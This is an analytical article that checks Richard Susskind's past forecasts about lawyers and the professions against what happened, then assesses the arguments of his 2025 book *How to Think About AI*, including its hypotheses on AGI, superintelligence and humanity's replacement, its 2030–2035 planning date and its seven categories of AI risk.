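# Richard Susskind's How to Think About AI (2025): its forecasts of automation and risk

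## Susskind's forecasts about lawyers and other professions, 1996 to 2023

*How to Think About AI: A Guide for the Perplexed* (Oxford University Press, March 2025) is a short book for general readers by Richard Susskind, a British writer on law and technology. Susskind argues that people should judge artificial intelligence by its results, and that governments and businesses should plan for human-level AI between 2030 and 2035. Much of his case rests on forecasts. He has published forecasts about lawyers since 1996, and the earlier ones are now old enough to check.

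### Expert systems and an early mistake

Susskind wrote his doctorate on AI and law at Oxford between 1983 and 1986. Researchers in the field were building expert systems, programs that hold a specialist's knowledge as explicit rules and apply them to a user's answers. He and Phillip Capper, who chaired Oxford's law school, built one on Britain's Latent Damage Act 1986. It told non-experts whether the statute applied to them and when their time to sue ran out. In *Systems vs. Mindsets*, an American Arbitration Association interview about the 2025 book, Susskind recalled that the system's decision tree had over two million paths. The publisher of Capper and Susskind's *Latent Damage Law* sold the system as two floppy disks and a hardback. No industry developed around legal expert systems, and *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System* describes them as a failure.

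Susskind's first wrong forecast dates from the 1980s. *The Future of the Professions* (Susskind and Susskind 2018), a paper by Richard and his son Daniel, an economist, recalls that researchers then thought no computer could beat a chess champion, because an expert system needed an expert who could explain each step and a champion could only appeal to intuition. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by considering up to 330 million moves a second, without imitating his thinking. The Susskinds call the mistaken belief that a machine can match an expert only by copying how the expert thinks the "AI Fallacy". Most of what Susskind has since written about AI starts by rejecting that belief.

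Generative AI, the kind behind ChatGPT, uses patterns learned from large amounts of data to produce content such as text, images and code on request. Susskind told the American Arbitration Association that he had not imagined anything so powerful in the 1980s or 1990s, and that it came far sooner than he had expected.

Susskind worked in a law firm in the early 1990s, became an independent adviser in 1997, and from 1998 to 2023 served as technology adviser to the Lord Chief Justice, the head of the judiciary in England and Wales. He has mainly advised professional firms on the changes he forecasts, which is a reason not to rely only on his own account of how the forecasts turned out.

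### *The Future of Law* (1996)

In 1996, Susskind predicted that lawyers would move from advising mainly one client at a time to building information services for many people to use. Widdison (1996), reviewing the book in *Future Perfect?*, reports that Susskind expected clients to pay a fixed charge for each use and a "latent legal market" to open up among people who found law firms too expensive or impractical to consult. Widdison read the book as covering thirty years or more, but Susskind has since described it as a twenty-year forecast, which puts the deadline at 2016.

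Susskind's best-known correct forecast was that email would become the main way for lawyers and clients to communicate. He made it when only one person in 25 in the UK was online. *Letting Go of Old Ideas* (Henderson, 2014) quotes Susskind's account of senior officials of the Law Society of England and Wales saying that he should not be allowed to speak in public. He was also right that the internet would displace the library for legal research. The online auctions for legal services and online "deal rooms" that he predicted had not caught on about a decade later, when Rappaport interviewed him for *The end of lawyers?*. Susskind conceded the point and said "their day will come yet".

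The book's larger claims did less well. *Towards ‘Open Lawyering’* (2011), an article from the Society for Computers and Law, reviews twelve shifts that the book predicted. Its author, a technology lawyer, found that statutes and legal guidance had become easy to obtain, but that most charging was still based on hourly rates and lawyers were doing broadly the same advisory work as in 1996. Susskind had expected traditional practice to shrink to a "relatively small fraction" of the profession. The author was generalising partly from clients of the author's own firm, who may have been unusually keen on having a lawyer. Even so, the book's central prediction had not come true by 2011, five years before the end of the forecast period.

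Susskind's estimate of his own timing error grew between 2013 and 2019. In 2013 he told Nicholson (2013), in *Moving up the gears*, that the forecast was off by two or three years and that the change would come before the end of the decade. In 2019 he told Legal Talk Network (2020) that he thought he had the direction right but was "probably five years out". He did not specify either time what would count as the change having happened.

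### *The End of Lawyers?* (2008)

The next book centred on decomposition, which means splitting professional work into tasks and giving each to the cheapest competent person or system. *The future* (Nicholson, 2008) reports a speech from that year in which Susskind laid out five stages of legal service. Work begins as bespoke, done once for one client. Firms then standardise it with checklists and forms, systematise it with software, and package it so that non-lawyers can use it. Finally, it becomes a commodity whose price tends towards zero. Susskind held that the market steadily pulls work towards this last stage. He already separated the automation of existing processes from innovation, a distinction he develops in the 2025 book.

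Susskind's predictions about lawyers vary in severity between sources. In *Legal profession is on the brink of fundamental change*, an extract published before the book, he wrote that the jobs of many traditional lawyers would be "substantially eroded and often eliminated", while new law jobs would emerge. He told Rappaport that a great many lawyers would find their traditional work no longer viable within ten years. Adam Smith, Esq., a blog on the business of law, quotes a milder passage from the book, in which he wrote that lawyers unwilling to change would "struggle to survive" in the coming decade.

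Prism Legal, the blog of a consultant who worked in legal outsourcing, disputed the extracts when they appeared. The consultant wrote that the market had barely changed in twenty years and that the real test would be a fall in the number of lawyers per head of population. Susskind offered no such test. The market did come under strain after the financial crisis. Henderson reports that large American firms took on 5,600 summer associates in 2012, down from 11,300 in 2002, because clients would no longer pay for juniors' time. That fits Susskind's account of cost pressure better than his account of technology, and little of the work moved to new kinds of provider. By 2021 such providers served just over 1.5 percent of a global market worth $850–900 billion, according to The Practice's *Vertically Integrated Legal Service* (2021), an article that Susskind co-wrote.

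A 2023 retrospective in the Law Society Gazette is kinder. It credits the book with identifying automated document assembly, constant connection between lawyer and client, electronic marketplaces for legal services, and embedded legal knowledge. The last means building a rule into a system so that users comply without having to know it. Susskind usually illustrates this with the card game Patience. A player with real cards can cheat by putting a red five on a red six, but the computer version sends the card back. The Gazette saw the idea "on the cusp of reality" in smart contracts, programs that carry out the terms of an agreement automatically. That is a rather thin success after fifteen years. The Gazette also noted the book's oddest gap, which is that artificial intelligence, the subject of Susskind's doctorate, plays only a small part in it.

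### *Tomorrow's Lawyers* (2013)

Susskind wrote *Tomorrow's Lawyers* (2013) for students and young lawyers. It opens with the claim that legal institutions will change more in the next two decades than in the past two centuries. This forecast has a deadline of 2033 but includes no way to measure the change. Some of the book's smaller claims are easier to check.

Susskind expected most major Western jurisdictions to follow England and Wales within about ten years and let non-lawyers own and run legal businesses. Eight years later, he wrote in The Practice that regulation in many jurisdictions still barred businesses other than law firms from delivering legal services. He also predicted that most small firms would have little future beyond 2020, according to Legal Futures' *Susskind*, a news report on the book. He exempted any firm with a specialist or personal service that some market would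 pay for, but probably every surviving small firm could claim that exemption.

In 2015 Susskind made a more exact forecast: computers already outperformed junior lawyers at e-discovery, the search of electronic documents for evidence, and by 2020 "nothing would be done by humans" there, according to Legal Futures' *Consultancy chief challenges Susskind over impact of technology*. Taken literally, the forecast was wrong, since the 2021 article describes lawyers as "heavily involved" at the start of the process, setting the scope and training the systems, and reviewing the output at the end. It also names e-discovery as the one field in which outside providers had grown large, so he picked the right field but overstated how fully computers would replace people in it.

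Susskind was too cautious about AI. In 2013, nine years before ChatGPT appeared, he told Nicholson that people would one day describe a legal problem to a machine and get an answer, but that he was "absolutely not saying" this would happen within a decade.

In the sentence Henderson quotes from the book, Susskind writes that people who hope for a career like their parents' generation's will be disappointed. He mentions neither pay nor a date there, though some readers also fault the book for forecasting that young lawyers' rewards would fall. Legal Cheek's review *Goodbye Solicitor And Barrister, Hello 'Legal Process Analyst'* does mention money, reporting Susskind's view that people entering law for the money will earn "far less than they hope". That compares earnings with hopes, so a rise in salaries would not by itself refute it. High pay at leading firms would also be weak evidence against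 it, because other lawyers' incomes can fall at the same time. In surveys of Chicago lawyers that Henderson cites, mean income at large firms rose from $144,985 to $271,706 between 1975 and 1995, adjusted for inflation, while that of lawyers practising alone fell from $115,694 to $80,075.

### The two futures of 2015

In *The Future of the Professions*, Richard and Daniel Susskind extended the argument to doctors, teachers, accountants, architects, journalists and clergy. They argue that people need professionals because nobody can know everything, and that society has granted the professions exclusive rights over certain work in return for their expertise. They think this bargain is failing, mainly because most people cannot afford first-rate professional help.

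They then describe two futures. In the first, professionals use technology to do their traditional work more efficiently, so the technology complements them, in economists' terms. In the second, increasingly capable systems substitute for professionals by taking over their tasks, either alone or when used by people very unlike today's professionals. The Susskinds expect both futures to develop in parallel in the medium term and the second to dominate in the long run. The 2025 book draws the same contrast throughout.

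The Susskinds defend their forecast of replacement against professionals who say that a machine cannot exercise judgement. They reply that the problem judgement solves is uncertainty, and ask whether a machine could handle uncertainty better. Their example is a Stanford system that compared photographs of skin lesions with 129,450 past cases and identified cancers as accurately as leading dermatologists. The example shows that a machine can replace professionals in a task, but not how many tasks are like that. The forecast also gives no date for "the long run", so nothing that has happened so far could count against it.

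For the medium term they did forecast "substantial redeployment" rather than mass unemployment in the professions, with thirteen new roles such as data scientist and knowledge engineer. Susskind told the Law Society's management conference in May 2016 that the 2020s would be a decade "of redeployment not unemployment". He also said that AI would be able to diagnose and respond to clients' legal problems. The Law Society Gazette reported that he expected this "in the coming years"; only Collins (2016), in *Stark warning from Susskind*, gives a ten-year deadline. On either version the forecast has held up fairly well, because within seven years ChatGPT was answering legal questions and offering guidance, though often wrongly, as Susskind himself says. In the same month he made a bolder forecast, telling Garber (2016), in *Traditional lawyer model under threat*, that the traditional role of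 the lawyer would probably change radically, or even disappear, within fifteen years, that is, by 2031.

### Online courts, and the concession of 2021

Before publishing *Online Courts and the Future of Justice* (2019), Susskind had helped write a 2015 proposal for online dispute resolution in England and Wales. SCL's *Has the Future Arrived?* (2016) records that the idea won backing from judges and money from the government. His slogan was that court is a service and not a place. In ABA Journal's *Looking Ahead at 2020*, he predicted that within a decade the parties to huge numbers of cases would submit arguments and evidence online and never gather in a courtroom. The pandemic moved many hearings to video within months, but these were still hearings rather than the online submissions he had predicted, and his forecast runs to 2029. Susskind (2019) wrote that AI systems that make binding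 decisions were "some years away".

Susskind made the plainest correction of his career two years after that book, in an article written with Neville Eisenberg, a former managing partner of the law firm Berwin Leighton Paisner. It appeared in the May/June 2021 issue of The Practice, the magazine of Harvard Law School's Center on the Legal Profession. They criticised a familiar picture of legal work as a pyramid, with expert lawyers at the top, cheaper providers handling routine process at the base, and technology taking over work from the base upwards. They called this "an oversimplification" and wrote that the extent to which legal work could be reduced to administration and process "has been overstated".

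They gave several reasons. A low-value matter can raise a very hard legal question, so nobody can sort work by value and send the low-value part to non-lawyers. Somebody with legal training has to catch anomalies and handle what the playbook leaves out. Few firms knew how to split up a matter, outsource the parts and recombine the results, and clients preferred a single supplier anyway. After fifteen years, the approach had not given clients the savings they wanted.

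Legal Futures' *Susskind*, a report on the article, made this sound slightly more definite by having him acknowledge that "lawyers are needed for all legal jobs". In the article, those words are part of a conditional sentence that begins "If it is accepted that". But the surrounding text states outright that the involvement of lawyers is "at the heart of reliable legal service", which is nearly the same claim.

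The article is a real retreat from the decomposition Susskind had advocated. In 2013 he told Nicholson that non-lawyers could do seven of the nine tasks in a lawsuit. In the article, supervising routine document work is irreducibly a lawyer's job, though only "for now at least", and firms should use more AI within a single service that combines lawyers, process and technology. Eisenberg was by then running a business that sold such a service. The article therefore withdraws a claim about handing work to cheaper people but leaves the long-run forecast of replacement by machines unchanged.

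### Forecasts for 2030

In September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release, Susskind told 350 lawyers at the Law Society of Northern Ireland's centenary conference that the coming decade would bring redeployment, not unemployment. The Law Society of Ireland's *Warning* (2022) reports the speech, in which he also said that technologies not yet invented would transform the legal world by 2030. In 2016 he had made the same redeployment forecast for the 2020s, so its end date had moved from 2029 to 2032.

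A year later, as he stepped down as adviser to the judiciary, he was more guarded. He said that most short-term predictions about AI and law had overstated its impact and that most long-term ones had understated it. Legal Futures' *Susskind ends time as LCJ’s tech adviser as he predicts AI future* reports him saying that the legal world would not be "turned on its head" in the next couple of years, but that by 2030 it could be. The short-term prediction could have turned out wrong but seems to have held, since in the 2025 interview he still described the fundamental change in the need for lawyers as still to come. His statement about 2030 says only that an upheaval is possible, so it will remain true even if none arrives.

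## The 2025 book on work: automation, innovation and elimination

Susskind's argument about work runs from chapter 3 to chapter 7 of *How to Think About AI* and begins with a disagreement about ChatGPT. In February 2023 Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and two co-authors wrote in the Wall Street Journal that ChatGPT heralded an intellectual revolution. Twelve days later the linguist Noam Chomsky, also with two co-authors, wrote in the New York Times about its "false promise". Susskind thinks they disagreed because they were looking at different things. LLRX's review of the book, *Richard Susskind on AI for Lawyers*, explains that Chomsky is his example of a process-thinker, who judges AI by how it works inside, and Kissinger is his example of an outcome-thinker, who judges it by its results.

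Reviewers disagree about whether Susskind takes sides. In *Richard Susskind*, a review for the Irish Mathematical Society, Lyu (2025) takes Susskind to mean that both views are useful. In *Susskind, R.: How to Think About AI*, a review in a Czech law journal, Mlčáková (2025) complains that his own preference is obvious. Mlčáková's reading is more accurate, at least on work, where Susskind answers most objections by accusing the objector of process-thinking.

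### The AI fallacy, not-us thinking and the quasi- terms

Susskind uses the distinction between process and outcomes to explain the AI fallacy, the mistake of thinking that a machine must copy how an expert works to match the expert's results. His son Daniel makes the same point in a Gresham College lecture (Susskind, 2026), describing image-recognition systems that find statistical patterns in millions of labelled pictures without mimicking human vision.

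This removes one reason to expect machines to fail at a task without giving any reason to expect success. Process can also be good evidence about outcomes. A record of good results covers only the cases somebody has tried, so predicting how a system will behave in an unusual case may require knowing how it works.

Not-us thinking is professionals' belief that AI will replace other people's work but not their own. Richard and Daniel Susskind noticed it while studying eight professions for their 2015 book. Doctors saw great potential for AI in law and accounting, and lawyers saw it in audit and journalism. In a Law Society Gazette review, also titled *How to Think About AI*, Cross connects this to process-thinking, arguing that a lawyer who has learned that generative AI is "a glorified text-prediction engine" can use that limited knowledge to support the conclusion that law is safe.

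Susskind calls the pattern incoherent, and the professions cannot all be right about one another. But they could be wrong about their own work or about other people's. People know the hidden difficulties of their own job and tend to miss those of other jobs, so perhaps doctors are right about medicine and wrong about law. Susskind told the American Arbitration Association that he wrote the book without AI because using it felt like cheating, and admitted that this resembled the not-us thinking he criticises in lawyers. His excuse was that more is at stake in public dispute resolution than in writing books.

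Professionals who think their own work is exempt from automation usually appeal to judgement, empathy or creativity. In chapter 5, Susskind concedes that machines have none of these in the human sense, and calls what they do instead quasi-judgement, quasi-empathy and quasi-creativity. In Lyu's example, a chatbot that feels nothing can still comfort someone in distress. Susskind told Marr (2025), in *AI Could Reshape Humanity And We Have No Plan For It*, that creativity is "a distinctively human process" but that machines certainly produce novel output. The new terms are useful because they stop an argument about definitions, but somebody still has to find out how good the quasi- version is for each kind of work.

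### Three ways of using technology

Chapter 6 distinguishes three uses of technology. Automation means doing existing tasks the same way, but faster or more cheaply. Innovation, in Susskind's sense, means achieving a desired result by a method that was not possible before. Elimination means removing the problem, so that nobody needs a service to solve it.

His main example is surgery. A robot that does part of the surgeon's work is automation, and a non-invasive therapy that replaces the operation is innovation. Preventive medicine is elimination. Susskind described to Marr tiny monitors that would detect illness before symptoms appeared. He was already making this point in 2017, when he told two thousand neurosurgeons that patients want health, not neurosurgeons, as he recalls in *AI, work and ‘outcome-thinking’* (Susskind, 2018). He added that in about fifty years, around 2067, people would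 find it remarkable that surgeons used to cut bodies open.

Other examples come from transport. Carmakers are designing driverless cars rather than robots to sit in the driver's seat, as Botsford recounts in *Book review* for Legal Cheek. In the 1890s, horse manure was piling up dangerously in the world's big cities. The problem went away because cars replaced the horses, not because anyone built a better machine for clearing manure.

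Whether a technology counts as innovation or elimination depends on the problem being considered. The car was an innovation for passengers, who gained a new way of getting across town, but elimination for street cleaners. Susskind's wording is also inconsistent, since he described elimination to Marr as removing "the tasks for which the human service used to exist", which most innovations also do. The categories work best if one first chooses the problem and then asks whether the technology solves it or prevents it.

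Mlčáková reports that Susskind's examples for law are more efficient legal practice, online dispute resolution and dispute avoidance. To see how the three differ, suppose a customer will not pay a small supplier's £9,000 invoice, a case that is not from the book.

- With automation, the supplier's solicitor uses AI to draft the demand letter and the court claim in minutes instead of hours. The case then goes through the same court in the same way, perhaps for a lower fee.
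- With innovation, the supplier and the customer upload the contract, the delivery records and their messages to an online service. A judge, or eventually an AI system, decides the case from the documents. Neither side needs an advocate, because there is no hearing.
- With elimination, the customer pays the money into a secure account when placing the order, and the system releases it once both sides confirm delivery. The invoice never goes unpaid, so there is nothing to take to court.

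Releasing payment when the customer confirms delivery cannot eliminate every dispute. If the goods arrive broken, the customer will refuse to confirm, and the two sides will still disagree over payment. If the system released the money anyway, the customer would have to sue instead of the seller. Susskind allows for this by speaking of dispute containment as well as avoidance, meaning that technology should also keep small disagreements from growing.

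In 2008, Susskind had already described embedded legal knowledge, a form of elimination in which the rule is built into the system. His standard for innovation is stricter than ordinary usage. In an earlier interview, ABA Journal's *The New Normal*, he gave videoconferencing as an example of automation, so by his standard the pandemic's video hearings were automation too.

### Why he thinks economists underestimate AI

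Many studies of AI and employment divide a job into tasks and estimate how many of them a machine could do. Susskind objects that this measures only automation. His 2018 essay uses the example of court advocates. No robot was close to making a closing speech to a judge, so a researcher counting tasks would have marked advocacy as safe. But if the parties send their evidence and arguments to the judge electronically, nobody makes a closing speech, and the advocate loses that work even though no machine can do it.

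The example shows that a task count can be too low, but not that task counts are too low in general, because they can also be too high. Susskind's own decomposition of legal work was a task-based analysis, and by 2021 he had conceded that it overstated how much work lawyers could hand over. Researchers who count the tasks that AI can do may make the same mistake. Susskind says that task-based analysis "greatly understates" the effect of AI, but he offers no estimate from outcome-thinking to compare with the economists'.

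He also claims, according to Mlčáková, that automation is the only one of the three changes a business can make while it keeps operating. The invoice example suggests why. A law firm can start using drafting software with the same staff, clients and fees. To run the secure payment system, it would need different staff and a different source of income, and each success would take a client away from its litigators. An established firm could still set up the new service alongside the old one, so the claim holds only for organisations that want to carry on as before, as most apparently do. In September 2026 Legal Futures reported Susskind's view that many elite law firms privately see AI as a way to raise profits within their traditional pyramid of partners and juniors. He expects innovation to come more from start-ups, which have no such pyramid to protect.

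### Assistance as a stage

Susskind told the American Arbitration Association in 2025 that for the next two or three years law firms would mostly use AI to become more productive and profitable. In the long run, by which he means the 2030s, he expects it to help people and organisations do legal work without lawyers. Assistance is therefore a stage on the way to the second of the two futures he described in 2015, in which systems take over professionals' tasks. He thinks competing with these systems is "a daft career plan" for a young lawyer, who should learn to build them instead, though he says only that this work will last "for some time at least".

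AI will remain an assistant to professionals only if a professional working with AI continues to do better than AI alone. But Susskind predicts that keeping a human in the loop will "more likely diminish than improve performance", in the introduction to the 30th anniversary edition of *The Future of Law*, quoted by Legal Futures.

Hilborne (2026), in *Sales*, reports that Lord Sales, deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, predicts a smaller, better-trained "expert cadre" of lawyers and judges who supervise AI, and advises training them without it. Both he and Susskind expect fewer traditional lawyers, but they disagree about whether the remaining ones will still be needed to check the machine. In his 2018 essay, Susskind concedes a point in Sales's favour, that a new system might depend on keeping some of the old people and processes to feed it. Lawyers who can spot a machine's mistakes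 are a plausible example. If firms stop training juniors because AI does their work, in twenty years they may have nobody competent to supervise it.

Susskind is most persuasive about people who have no lawyer. He distinguishes legal needs that lawyers meet badly from those that nobody meets. Where a need is unmet, an AI system has to be better than no help, but it does not have to match a good solicitor. He adds that some help is no better than none.

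### The judgement objection

Susskind says that for many lawyers the "killer objection" is that a machine cannot exercise judgement. He replies, as he did in the 2018 paper with Daniel, that judgement is a way of handling uncertainty. In September 2026 he added that asking whether AI has judgement is like asking whether submarines can swim. He said machines "manifestly and absolutely" can handle uncertainty, because they learn from vast amounts of data while a human has only limited personal experience. He concludes that the objection "falls away".

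This is a good answer when the uncertainty is about facts. A lawyer who estimates a client's chance of winning is making a prediction, and a system trained on far more cases may well predict better. But professionals also deal with uncertainty about what to want. A woman may know her exact chances of winning a lawsuit against her brother over their mother's will and still not know whether to sue.

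John Flood, a legal academic, raised something close to this objection against the 2018 essay. In a blog post that Legal Futures reported, he wrote that trusted advisers "don't deliver outcomes" but offer interpretations and unexpected ideas. Susskind answers that people who insist on a trusted adviser are confusing means with ends. He grants in the same essay that clients may not know what they need, but calls the point peripheral. It looks more central than that, because if part of an adviser's job is to help the client decide which outcome to pursue, nobody can specify the outcome first and then shop around for the cheapest way to get it. An AI system might also be able to help the client decide, but evidence that it handles uncertainty about facts does not establish this.

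Accountability is a separate matter. Legal Futures' *AI can do the work but it cannot inherit the lawyer’s duty* (2026) examines what happens when lawyers hand their thinking to AI but remain personally responsible for judgements they may not have reasoned through. Skill at handling uncertainty doesn't solve this problem, since even an excellent system will sometimes be wrong and the client will want somebody to sue. The law could make the company that supplies the system liable, so the need for accountability does not by itself prove that a human lawyer is necessary. Botsford notes that Susskind proposes, elsewhere in the book, a new kind of legal personality that would let the law impose duties on AI systems. Such a duty is worth little to an injured client unless there is money to pay compensation.

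Lord Sumption, a retired Supreme Court judge, makes the opposing case on trust. Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges* quotes his view that people will not accept adverse decisions from a machine "as readily as they will accept them from a human being". Susskind cannot dismiss this as process-thinking, because the loser's acceptance of the decision is one of the outcomes a court exists to produce. He believes that machines can win users' confidence, but neither he nor Sumption offers much evidence. Bridget McCormack, chief executive of the American Arbitration Association and formerly chief justice of Michigan, told Susskind that lawyers doubt anyone will want her organisation's AI-based dispute resolution, while business owners ask how soon she can finish it. Her account is limited evidence because she is building the product, and businesses choosing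 a quick way to settle a contract dispute are in a very different position from a defendant facing prison.

Susskind has softened his position on criminal law. In 2018 he accepted that some working practices might be valuable for their own sake, but said he struggled to find examples and did not generally accept the courtroom as one. By 2026 he had written that criminal law might be different because society may regard human involvement as "intrinsically important". This exception depends on public opinion, so it would presumably no longer apply if that opinion changed.

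A fair trial is a harder case for the distinction between process and outcome. Susskind writes in his essay that litigants do not want courts but want their disputes "resolved fairly and with finality". But "fairly" describes a process. If a court convicts a guilty man without letting him answer the evidence, the verdict is right but the trial is unfair. Susskind could count a fair hearing as an outcome, but then any process that people value could also count as one, and the distinction would no longer settle any argument.

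Susskind argues that judges often give "ostensible reasons" instead of their real ones, so nobody should demand more from machines. But an appeal court can check an ostensible reason against the law and the evidence without knowing what the judge was thinking, and the losing side needs one to appeal. An online service for unpaid invoices could let both sides answer the evidence, give reasons and allow an appeal, all without a courtroom or speeches. Susskind's argument is therefore much stronger there than it is for a murder trial.

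Even where people agree on the outcome they want, somebody has to measure it. Susskind predicted in 2018 that clients would switch once the alternatives were "demonstrably" cheaper, better, quicker or more convenient. Jones (2026), in *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"*, reports a review that found the justice system measures AI by its efficiency and not by whether it helps people deal with their legal problems. McCormack similarly complained that lawyers, unlike doctors, have no tradition of testing their work in randomised trials.

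## The 2025 book on the future: six hypotheses, a date for AGI and seven kinds of risk

Most of Susskind's long-term forecasts concern systems that nobody has built yet, and trials can only show how well today's systems work. Chapter 2 gives his reasons for expecting these future systems. According to Mlčáková, he starts from five ideas: machines are becoming hugely capable, the technologies that support them keep improving, this progress has no end point, technologies not yet invented will shape the future, and people already do not fully understand how AI works.

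The improvement is easiest to measure in computing power. Susskind told Marr that the computing power available to train AI doubles every six months, which means 20 doublings in a decade. The published interview gives this as a billion-fold increase, but 20 doublings is about a million-fold. In a note in the book, Susskind adds that the doubling time may be slowing to ten months. At that rate, a decade would bring only 12 doublings, a roughly four-thousand-fold increase. Computing power is an input, so these figures do not show what the resulting systems will be able to do.

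Susskind expects technologies not yet invented to have a far greater impact in the 2030s than today's tools, according to *Book talk* (2025), the Oxford Martin School's announcement of a public discussion of the book. In a passage that LLRX quotes, he calls most predictions "irredeemably flawed" because they ignore these technologies. He has some reason to think so, since generative AI surprised him too. But nobody can say what an uninvented technology will do or when it will appear, which is a reason to be less sure of any forecast about the 2030s, including his.

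Susskind calls it "technological myopia" to judge what AI will do in the long run by the faults of today's systems. A lawyer who catches a chatbot inventing a case and concludes that AI will never do legal research is making this mistake. He calls it "irrational rejectionism" to dismiss the technology without having properly tried it. He used the second term at a London event, according to *The Legal Profession Isn’t Ready for What's Coming* (2026), a report by Axiom, the legal services company that hosted him.

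The charge of myopia is fair against people who say AI will "never" do something, but some faults last a long time. The expert systems of the 1980s depended on handwritten rules, and improving them didn't remove that weakness. Researchers eventually got round it with a different method, machine learning. Somebody who judged expert systems by their faults in 1988 would have been right about those systems, but wrong to draw the same conclusion about AI in general.

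### Six hypotheses

The book sets out five hypotheses about where AI is heading and later adds a sixth. Susskind went through all of them at the London event:

- **Hype:** AI's limitations prevent widespread adoption, the bubble bursts, and people go back to their old ways of working.
- **GenAI+:** Today's generative systems become fully reliable and need less supervision, but progress more or less stops there.
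- **AGI (artificial general intelligence):** AI matches human performance across the full range of cognitive tasks.
- **Superintelligence:** AI exceeds human performance and builds the next generation of AI, which sets off a rapid chain reaction.
- **Singularity:** Humans merge with machines that extend their minds.
- **AI evolution:** Humanity creates an intelligence greater than its own, which eventually replaces it.

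Susskind disagrees with the hype hypothesis, though he accepts that it has serious proponents. Axiom reports that he takes the AGI hypothesis most seriously for planning but did not declare a winner. *Is the future bright?* (2025), a review of the book in The Critic, describes him as unhappy with the first five hypotheses and focused on the sixth, AI evolution. The two accounts are compatible if he is thinking of AGI for the next decade and AI evolution for the far future.

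Susskind attributes the idea of AI evolution to cosmologists such as Martin Rees. The argument is that the universe is 13.8 billion years old and humans have existed for only a couple of hundred thousand years, so humanity's only contribution to the cosmos may be to create its own successor. Humans' recent arrival is not evidence that anything will replace them.

Several of the hypotheses could come true one after another. Generative AI might become reliable in 2028 and keep improving, and AGI might then lead to superintelligence. The step from AGI to superintelligence would be the biggest, because AI systems would take over the work of improving AI. Susskind told the London audience that, according to Anthropic, AI had written nearly 100 percent of the code in recent versions of its Claude model. This is weaker evidence of that shift than it seems, since people can still decide what to build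 and which experiments to run when AI writes all the code.

### A date to plan for

Susskind defines AGI as a system whose output matches that of humans across all tasks that need cognitive skill. The definition follows from his outcome-thinking, so AGI does not have to think like a person. This standard is demanding, because AGI would not have arrived if people were still better at even a few such tasks. Most of the changes to work that he describes would need much less. For example, a system that matched solicitors at law could threaten their jobs even if it wrote poor novels and so was not AGI.

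Susskind told Marr that people should plan for AGI to arrive between 2030 and 2035, though he is not certain it will. Lyu calls this "not a prediction but a warning". Martin (2025), in *The AI Law Professor*, a column for lawyers, likewise treats the question "What if AGI…?" as a way to test a firm's assumptions rather than a prediction.

A planning assumption can be sensible even if the event is unlikely. Suppose a law firm could spend £1 million preparing for AGI, and that being caught unprepared would cost it £20 million. If preparing would prevent the whole loss, it is worth the money whenever the chance of AGI is above 5 percent. If 2035 passed without AGI, a forecast that it would arrive by then would have been wrong, but the firm's decision to prepare would still have been reasonable.

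This makes Susskind's advice hard to refute, but it still needs a probability. If the chance of AGI were 1 percent, the same firm would be wasting its money. Susskind gave Marr a range of dates but no probability. Yet he wants organisations to assume near-AGI and start work now on what they should become in the 2030s. He also accuses governments and businesses of "sleepwalking", which is fair only if the chance of AGI is substantial.

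Apart from the growth in computing power, his evidence is that AI developers have shortened their estimates. He says that leading developers put AGI 20 to 40 years away in 2022, and that many now put it five to ten years away. Martin cites the same change from the book. Five to ten years from 2025 is 2030 to 2035, so Susskind's range looks like the developers' estimate rather than an independent one.

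He also thinks the leaders of AI companies have too much of a vested interest to be objective. They have a reason to give early dates, which help attract investors. Their estimates are still worth something, since they see systems before release and may know more than outsiders. But anyone who doubts their objectivity needs other support for the date, and computing power alone does not provide it. In June 2026 Susskind was still reporting five to ten years, which by then meant 2031 to 2036. A one-year slip is little reason to doubt the forecast, but there will be much more reason if developers are still saying five to ten years in 2030.

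### Seven kinds of risk

In Chapter 8, Susskind sorts the risks of AI into seven categories. He calls them a "mountain range of threats" and includes the danger of using AI too little.

| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Existential | The end of humanity or the collapse of society | People lose control of a highly capable AI system |
| Catastrophe | Large-scale death, injury or damage short of extinction | Terrorists use AI to design a biological weapon |
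| Political | Threats to democracy and freedom, and concentrations of power | Faked videos of a candidate mislead voters |
| Socio-economic | Unemployment and inequality | Driverless vehicles replace people who drive for a living |
| Unreliability | Errors and invented facts | A chatbot cites a court case that does not exist |
| Reliance | Too much dependence on AI | A hospital cannot treat patients when its AI system fails |
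| Inaction | Failure to use AI where it would help | People who cannot afford a lawyer go without usable legal help |

The seven categories of risk overlap. Mlčáková places biased systems under unreliability, while LLRX puts bias under socio-economic risk. A recruitment system that wrongly marks down women belongs in both, because its scores are wrong and the result is unequal. Some categories describe how a system fails and others describe the resulting harm, so adding up the seven would count some dangers twice.

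Susskind proposes judging each risk by its likelihood, severity and time frame. These measures work well for the unreliability of AI in legal research. Invented cases are already turning up, so the likelihood is high and the time frame is now. The severity is usually limited, perhaps to a lost claim or an embarrassed lawyer, and somebody can often correct the error. Courts can conclude that lawyers should check their citations without predicting how AI will develop.

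For existential risk, the severity is as high as it can be, while the likelihood and time frame are both in dispute. Even a small probability would matter a great deal, since a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people amounts to an average of eight million deaths. But humanity has never gone extinct, so nobody can work out the probability from past cases, and a sceptic who puts it at one in a billion gets an average of eight deaths. These measures show that the disagreement is mostly about likelihood, but they don't help resolve it or determine how much certain, minor harm people should accept to avoid a remote chance of extinction.

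No one can assess the risk of inaction separately from the others either, because a precaution against one danger may delay something useful. If a regulator keeps an unreliable medical system off the market, some patients avoid a wrong diagnosis but others get no diagnosis. Susskind writes that "risk aversion brings its own risks", as quoted in a reader's review on Goodreads. The reader suspects that he leans towards pressing ahead and dealing with the consequences later. Including inaction among the risks does not show that, since a fair comparison has to count the benefits people would miss. Including it would be biased only if he scrutinised those benefits less than the harms.

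Susskind thinks AI could destroy humanity, through weapons or by accident, but probably will not. He nevertheless calls it "either disingenuous or plain daft" to dismiss talk of existential risk or catastrophe, according to Gibb's (2025) review in The Spectator, *Controlling AI is the great challenge of our age*. He wants people in a "high state of alert". In 2026 he said that nuclear technology was the closest comparison to AI, because the internet and the smartphone did not threaten human existence.

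People can consistently call a disaster unlikely and still demand precautions, as they do with nuclear accidents. The insult is harder to defend, because Susskind accepts that serious people believe the hype hypothesis, and anyone who expects AI to reach its limits soon has an honest reason to think extinction very remote. They may be mistaken, but he has to answer them with evidence of how likely extinction is. They would have less excuse for dismissing catastrophe, since terrorists might do great damage with systems well short of AGI.

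### Remedies, and warnings about regulation

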